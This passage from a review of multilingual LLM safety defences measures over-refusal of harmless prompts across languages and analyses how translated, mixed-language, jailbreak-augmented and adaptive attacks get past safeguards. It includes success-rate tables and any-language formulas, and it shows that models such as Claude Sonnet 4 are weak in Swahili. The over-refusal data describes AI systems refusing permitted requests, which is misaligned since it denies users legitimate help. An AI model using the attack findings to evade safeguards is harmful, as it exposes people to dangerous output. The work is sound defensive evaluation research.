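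*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) translated parts of 60 XSTest prompts into Spanish and Chinese, making nine versions of each. Only 50 prompts passed the study's checks in all nine versions. On four models, translating a component changed the refusal rate by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and no change was distinguishable from zero. With 50 prompts, a change of 8 points is only four answers, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

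Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building the test in several languages from the start. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) introduced MORBench, an automatically built set of 8,400 harmless prompts that seem toxic. The prompts cover 12 categories and seven languages, none of them low-resource.

Neuwinger and colleagues cover many more languages, and their templates give each harmless prompt nearly the same wording as a harmful one. They measure over-refusal only on prompts that a model can safely answer in full. If an answer would have to leave out dangerous details, they use the prompt only for training.

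They also asked safety experts who were native or fluent speakers of 11 languages to check the prompts. The experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because a softened or fictional version still sounded harmful. This is a serious weakness, because a model could in principle refuse about a third of the "harmless" prompts and still agree with the experts every time.

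### What the tests of each defence covered

The table lists the harmless material used to test each defence, and whether the researchers reported how often the model refused it.

| Defence | Harmless material tested | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Defense | Inference and common-sense questions, 180 of each, in several languages | Not reported |
| Translated questions with stock refusals | Some general questions | Not reported |
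| Think-in-English prompt | None | Not reported |
| E-Proxy | Exam in English and five other languages | Not reported |
| MPO | Open-ended questions, exam and mathematics in English and six other languages | Not reported |
| MCD | AlpacaEval, in English | Not reported |
| MSD | Exam in 15 languages and mathematics in 11 | Tests mentioned, but no figures given |
| English DPO with consistency loss | Exam in several languages | Not reported |
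| Safety kernel | Mathematics and other ability tests | Not reported |
| Training to act on reasoning (*ACTR*) | XSTest | 4.4% before, 6.4% after |
| Shared safety pathways | XSTest and general tasks in several languages | Close to the original model's |

Miao and colleagues adjusted the shared pathways. Their check for unnecessary refusals is one of the more complete ones, covering ordinary tasks in several languages as well as XSTest. But the ordinary tasks don't look dangerous, and XSTest was written in English, so results on the original set are weak evidence of how the model responds to a harmless but alarming-sounding question in Bengali.

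In the *ACTR* experiment, training randomly chosen weights stopped attacks almost as well as the paper's own method, but it made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests in XSTest. No other test showed this, so the missing figures could matter a great deal.

AlpacaEval can reveal crude over-refusal in English. *Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models* used it to compare its method, MCD, with a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability. The filter cut Mistral's win rate from 29.55% to 17.23%, presumably by blocking ordinary requests. It also didn't reduce the success of attacks on MaliciousInstruct, which averaged 69.4% with the filter and 67.8% without it.

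Developers of guard models are more likely to count false alarms, because testing a classifier requires harmless prompts anyway. The MLJailDe and SEALGuard teams counted false alarms, but the Qwen team gave no rates by language.

### Refusal rates in different languages

Neuwinger and colleagues tested eight open models on two sets of prompts that paired harmful requests with harmless counterparts. One set, in 60 languages, came from 200 requests in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The other, in 44 languages, came from 500 requests in WildGuardMix, a safety training set. The table gives the percentage of translated harmful requests that succeeded and the percentage of harmless counterparts that the model refused. The last column shows refusals of harmless HarmBench prompts placed inside a jailbreak text.

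| Model | HarmBench, attack success | HarmBench, harmless refused | WildGuardMix, attack success | WildGuardMix, harmless refused | Harmless refused with jailbreak text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.4 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 17.0 | 31.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4 | 31.8 | 0.5 | 45.1 | 56.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 13.7 | 4.6 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.3 | 7.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 26.6 |
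| Apertus-8B | 10.1 | 10.2 | 10.5 | 12.2 | 5.3 |
| Apertus-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 14.2 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 1.9 | 25.1 | 2.8 | 29.6 | 8.7 |

Attack success on HarmBench fell by about 8 points from Apertus-8B to its successor, while refusals of harmless prompts rose by about 15 points. This would have looked like a clear improvement in an evaluation based only on attack success. Qwen3.5 resisted translated attacks without refusing so many harmless prompts, though its refusal rate was much higher on the WildGuardMix prompts. Gemma-4 may have had low refusal rates partly because it generated the prompts.

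These rates are averages over all the languages, so they don't show which languages get the extra refusals. *TukaBench* (2026), a test for African languages, compares languages directly and sorts the answers to harmless prompts into compliance, refusal and "deflection", which covers off-target and incoherent replies. Models often refused close to half of the prompts, with no clear difference between English and the African languages. Deflection differed more clearly and was more common in the African languages.

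Models refuse ordinary questions far less often. *HealMed* (2026) asked four commercial models open-ended medical questions in nine languages and counted only explicit refusals that gave no useful information. GPT-4o refused none in English, 1.50% in Swahili and 2.00% in Zulu. Nearly all of its refusals in the study were in those two African languages, though they numbered only about 14. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of questions overall, and Gemini-3-Flash refused none.

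Models do not always refuse harmless requests more often in low-resource languages, and some refuse more in English. *PowerBench* (2026), a study of bias in how models handle requests that would shift power, cites an experiment in which one of two models refused some neutral prompts in English but none in Swahili. It also cites a test in which five models were asked to translate criminal-law rulings into English, French, German and Italian. Two often refused, at rates that varied with the language, and the researchers attributed the pattern to each model's safety training rather than to the languages themselves.

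### How both errors could fall on the same speakers

A defence could still create such a pattern, because if a model separates harmful from harmless requests poorly in some language, pushing it to refuse more of the harmful ones will also make it refuse more of the harmless ones.

Balani and Panda's results for Qwen2.5-7B give a rough idea of the size of the problem. They measured how often a classifier scored a harmful request above a similarly worded harmless one. Suppose that the two groups' scores form bell curves of equal width, with centres *d* standard deviations apart. Then

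probability = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. A cut-off that catches 95% of the harmful requests also refuses this share of the harmless ones:

harmless requests refused = Φ(1.645 − *d*)

| Language | Measured probability | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.993 | 3% |
| Swahili | 0.786 | 70% |
| Amharic | 0.561 | 92% |

With a looser cut-off, Amharic speakers would get more harmful answers instead. No cut-off gives them both the safety and the usefulness that French speakers get. The calculation exaggerates the effect on everyday use, because the harmless requests closely resembled harmful ones and machine translation may have made the two harder to tell apart. A chatbot also may not use a single cut-off to decide what to refuse.

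Without an added defence, models seem more prone to answering harmful requests than to refusing harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues measured refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately, to check whether models simply follow instructions badly in low-resource languages. They found a selective failure, in which models often answered harmful requests in these languages while still answering harmless ones. A defence judged only by attack success may stop some or all of the harmful answers but make models refuse harmless requests as well.

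### What the defenders can reply

Developers have three main answers to the criticism that these methods cause over-refusal. One is that they mix ordinary examples into the training data, as Self-Defense does. This answer has the best support of the three, provided that some of the ordinary examples resemble the harmful ones. Experiments by Xue and colleagues and by Dherin and colleagues support it, but only in English. Neuwinger and colleagues provide the most direct multilingual evidence. They report that training on their paired prompts made models more resistant to attacks and reduced over-refusal. General examples such as exam questions or recipes may preserve a model's abilities without teaching it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

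Zhao and colleagues use a different safeguard in MPO, a loss term that limits changes to English representations. English ability scores hardly changed, but the English requests in the training data are all harmful, so the term never acts on a harmless request in any language. It also doesn't constrain the Swahili and Bengali representations. It may prevent over-refusal indirectly by limiting how far training changes the model, but without refusal rates there is no evidence that it does.

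The third reply is that refusals should be longer and explain the danger, as Deng and colleagues recommended. Kim and Kim's comparison is good evidence for this, but only for one model on an English test.

However, explanations don't seem to be enough to protect general ability. For their comparison of methods, Qin and colleagues had GPT-4o write safe answers that refused politely and said why. Training on these answers alone still cut Llama-3's exam score in German from 53.13% to 5.11%. They didn't test short refusals, which might have done even worse.

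## Attackers who choose the language or adapt to the defence

MultiJail, XSafety and AdvBench are fixed tests, with requests that were written and translated in advance and stay the same however a defence responds. In an adaptive test, the attack changes in response to the defence. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that this difference matters because an attacker who reads each reply and revises the next attempt can learn what a defence blocks and what it lets through.

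Attackers can adapt to different degrees. The simplest method is to repeat a request in other languages until one works. With a little more effort, an attacker can mix languages in one request or add someone else's published jailbreak text. The most demanding method is to design an attack with knowledge of the defence and revise it, by hand or with a second language model, until it succeeds. A fixed test can also include mixed languages or a published jailbreak text, but it is adaptive only if someone changes them after seeing how the defence responds.

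Deng and colleagues distinguish people who get harmful answers unintentionally, because they write in a language such as Bengali, from people who deliberately look for a language in which the model's defences are weak. For a Bengali speaker, the right measure is the rate of harmful answers in Bengali. A deliberate attacker needs only one language that works, so an average over languages understates the risk.

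### Trying one language after another

The any-language success rate is the share of harmful requests that succeed in at least one of the languages tested. In 2023, Deng and colleagues used MultiJail to measure it for ChatGPT and GPT-4 without any added defence. The table gives the results in percent, with and without a published English jailbreak text in front of each request.

| Languages the attacker can use | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | ChatGPT, jailbreak text | GPT-4, jailbreak text |
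|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, average of nine | 10.19 | 5.96 | 80.92 | 40.71 |
| Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese | 10.79 | 5.71 | 94.29 | 60.00 |
| Arabic, Korean and Thai | 26.98 | 9.21 | 94.29 | 59.68 |
| Bengali, Swahili and Javanese | 35.24 | 22.86 | 96.51 | 68.57 |
| All nine | 44.76 | 27.30 | 99.37 | 79.05 |

When the attacker could try all nine languages, plain requests succeeded more than four times as often against each model. The three low-resource languages account for most of the increase. With the jailbreak text, 313 of the 315 requests succeeded against ChatGPT in at least one language.

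Deng and colleagues reported only averages for Self-Defense, so its any-language rate has to be estimated. If each of *n* languages failed independently with probability *p*, the rate would be

any-language rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With Self-Defense, the average unsafe rate was still 3.95%. If failures in each language were independent, an attacker who tried all nine languages would succeed on about 30% of requests. This overstates the risk, because a request that succeeds in one language is more likely to succeed in another. For ChatGPT without the defence, the same calculation gives 62%, but the measured rate was 44.76%.

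The measured rates allow a rough correction for the overlap between failures in different languages. The formula gives ChatGPT's 44.76% with about 5.5 languages and GPT-4's 27.30% with about 5.2. Using these values of *n* lowers the estimate for Self-Defense to about 20%. The overlap is greater with the jailbreak text, and the formula then matches both models' rates with only three independent languages. The average rate after Self-Defense was 60.00% with that text, which implies an any-language rate of about 94%. These estimates assume that the training didn't change how much the failures overlap.

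### Limits that need no assumption about overlap

The any-language rate is at least the rate in the worst language and at most the sum of the rates in all the languages. The table applies these limits to published MultiJail results, in percent. For Self-Defense, the figure before training is the measured rate. For MCD, "before" means with the written safety prompt. The Qwen3 row leaves out Swahili, where most failures were incoherent answers.

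| Defence and model | Languages | Before, at least | After, at least | After, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Defense, ChatGPT | 9 | 44.8 | 4.0 | 35.6 |
| E-Proxy, Llama3-8B | 10 | 25.1 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| MPO, Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 52.4 | 12.4 | 33.0 |
| MPO, Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 20.3 | 16.5 | 40.6 |
| MCD, Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 11.7 | 5.1 | 16.2 |
| On-policy MSD, Llama-3-8B | 10 | 69.5 | 5.1 | 20.3 |
| On-policy MSD, Qwen3-8B | 9 | 22.2 | 16.8 | 32.7 |

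The any-language rate must have fallen for Self-Defense, for E-Proxy, and for MPO and MSD on the Llama models, because the highest possible rate after each defence is below the lowest possible rate before it. For MPO on Gemma, MCD on Qwen2.5 and MSD on Qwen3, the possible ranges before and after overlap, so the rate may or may not have fallen.

E-Proxy has by far the best result. At most seven of the 315 requests can have succeeded in any language, though its over-refusal has not been measured. Against MPO, an attacker who picks Bengali succeeds on at least one request in eight, unless some of the Bengali answers counted as successes were irrelevant.

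All these figures are based on one attempt per language and at most ten languages. A real attacker can try again and has many more languages to choose from, including some in which the developer never trained or tested the model. But the attacker has to recognise a useful answer among the failures, possibly after machine translation.

Researchers who run MultiJail already have the model's answer to every request in every language, so they could report the exact share of requests that get an unsafe answer in at least one language, with no new experiments.

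### Requests that mix languages

Zhao and colleagues tested MPO on CSRT, a set of harmful requests that each combine up to ten languages. MPO cut the attack success rate from 18.10% to 1.59% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 4.76% to 1.90% on Gemma-2-9B. The percentages are consistent with a set of 315 requests, in which case successful attacks would have fallen from 57 to 5 on Llama and from 15 to 6 on Gemma. None of the nine other training methods tested lowered Gemma's rate.

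The result on Llama is encouraging because each training pair was in a single language, so the improvement evidently carried over to a kind of request that was not in the training data.

But CSRT is a fixed test, and its makers chose the mixtures without seeing how a model trained with MPO would respond. An adaptive attacker could change the mixture after each refusal, or stop mixing languages. Against Llama, a single well-chosen language worked better than CSRT's mixtures. Before training, mixed requests succeeded about 18% of the time, compared with 52% for plain Korean and 50% for plain Bengali. After MPO, plain Bengali requests still succeeded 12.38% of the time, nearly eight times as often as the mixed ones.

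### Published jailbreaks in ten languages

The broadest test of jailbreak texts across languages is a US study, *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025). It tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, two Qwen2.5 models and two Llama-3.1 models on harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench in ten languages. The requests were either plain or combined with one of two published jailbreaks. One jailbreak restates the request in formal logic, and the other surrounds it with text that earlier researchers had optimised to prevent refusals.

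Atil and colleagues conclude that models respond more safely to plain requests in high-resource languages but are more vulnerable to jailbreaks in them. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to the 200 HarmBench requests, averaged over the six models and the languages in each group.

| Languages | Plain | Formal logic | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Spanish, German and Chinese | 8.0 | 52.0 | 62.0 |
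| Turkish, Arabic and Korean | 16.0 | 51.4 | 66.3 |
| Bengali, Swahili and Telugu | 27.6 | 36.8 | 64.5 |

The averages support this conclusion for formal logic but not for the optimised text, which worked about equally well in all three groups. How well the optimised text worked in each language depended on the model. Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 99.0% of requests in English and 58.0% in Telugu, whereas GPT-4o gave them to 15.0% in English and 82.0% in Bengali.

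Atil and colleagues suggest that models are better at interpreting unusual prompts in the languages they know best. This explanation fits an older result from Deng and colleagues. When they translated their English jailbreak text into the language of each request, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. They suspected the model no longer fully understood the translated text. Incoherent answers may also explain some of the lower rates in Telugu, because Atil and colleagues left invalid answers out of their unsafe rates.

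When an attacker can choose the language, the differences between languages within each model matter more than the averages. On HarmBench, the optimised text never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 in English but succeeded 47.5% of the time in Swahili. An operator who tested it only in English would have concluded that the model was immune.

As a defence, Atil and colleagues tried a prompt that tells the model to check its own answer for harm. It worked well on the two commercial models. Under the optimised text, it cut Sonnet's rate in Swahili to zero and GPT-4o's rate in Bengali from 82% to 25%. On Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the English rate only from 99.0% to 97.5%, and on Llama-3.1-70B, it raised the English rate from 47.5% to about 84%. On plain English requests, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of unsafe answers from 11.5% to 27.5%. Atil and colleagues attribute the better results to stronger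 models' ability to follow instructions. The think-in-English prompt also relies on this ability.

They also trained small classifiers on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to plain requests and used them to screen other answers. The best versions reached F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.89 on answers to the two jailbreaks, though they had seen no jailbreaks in training. On other models' answers to plain requests, the best score was 0.68, and nearly half of the flagged answers were false alarms. These scores are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever of 18 classifier designs did best on the test data. Screening answers may be more reliable than screening requests, because a useful harmful answer has to contain the harm however the attacker disguised the request.

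Atil and colleagues did not test either defence against an adaptive attack. The optimised text had been tuned for GPT-4o, and they reused it on every model without retuning it against the self-checking prompt or the classifiers.

The results also suggest a limit to defences that copy English safety behaviour. Without a defence, the optimised text succeeded in English 94.5% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B and 99.0% against Qwen2.5-7B, two of the models that Zhao and colleagues trained with MPO. Matching safety behaviour in other languages to English can't be expected to stop an attack that already works in English. MPO also made Llama safer in English, but none of the three safety benchmarks used to test MPO includes optimised jailbreak text like this.

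### Attacks designed for the defence

Published jailbreak defences often fail against attacks tailored to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

None of the 12 is known to be one of the cross-lingual defences, but some work in similar ways. RPO, for example, is a safety prompt that its developers optimised automatically against known attacks, much as training optimises MCD's prompt. Two attacks tailored to RPO succeeded 96% and 98% of the time. MCD may not fail as badly, because it uses a different kind of prompt and different training objectives, but *Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models* acknowledges that a safety prompt is not enough.

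Guard models have the same weakness. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that two automated attacks, which revise their prompts after each failure, defeated Llama Guard 3. X-Guard and SEALGuard had outperformed that model on fixed tests. The paper proposes a defence that keeps learning from attacks, so its developers had an interest in showing that static defences fail, but the finding agrees with that of Nasr and colleagues.

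The table lists the attacks in the main tests of each cross-lingual defence.

| Defence | Attacks in its main tests |
|---|---|
| Self-Defense | Plain requests, and the same requests with one published jailbreak text |
| Think-in-English prompt | Requests from three XSafety categories |
| E-Proxy | Plain requests |
| MPO | Plain requests and a fixed set of mixed-language requests |
| MCD | Plain requests |
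| MSD | Plain requests |
| English DPO with consistency loss | Plain requests |
| MLJailDe | Translations of existing jailbreak texts |
| Qwen3Guard | Fixed sets of harmful prompts and answers |

No attacker in these tests responded to the defence, even by switching to another language after a refusal. Translate-first screening has not been tested against such attackers either, although one who knew about the translator could look for wording it mistranslates.

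Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who has ample computing power and knows how the defence works, and they deliberately ignore the resources an attack requires. A developer might object that this standard is too strict, because many real attackers will give up sooner and a defence that stops them is still useful. That objection has little force against any-language testing, because translating a request requires almost no resources.

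There is also little independent evidence. Qin and colleagues retested MPO, and Zhang, Guo and colleagues retested Self-Defense, but both groups had competing methods and used plain, fixed requests. Atil and colleagues cite MPO as an exception to the English focus of earlier defences but didn't test it. No group without a competing method appears to have published a test of E-Proxy, MPO, MCD or MSD, and nobody appears to have published an attack tailored to any of them.
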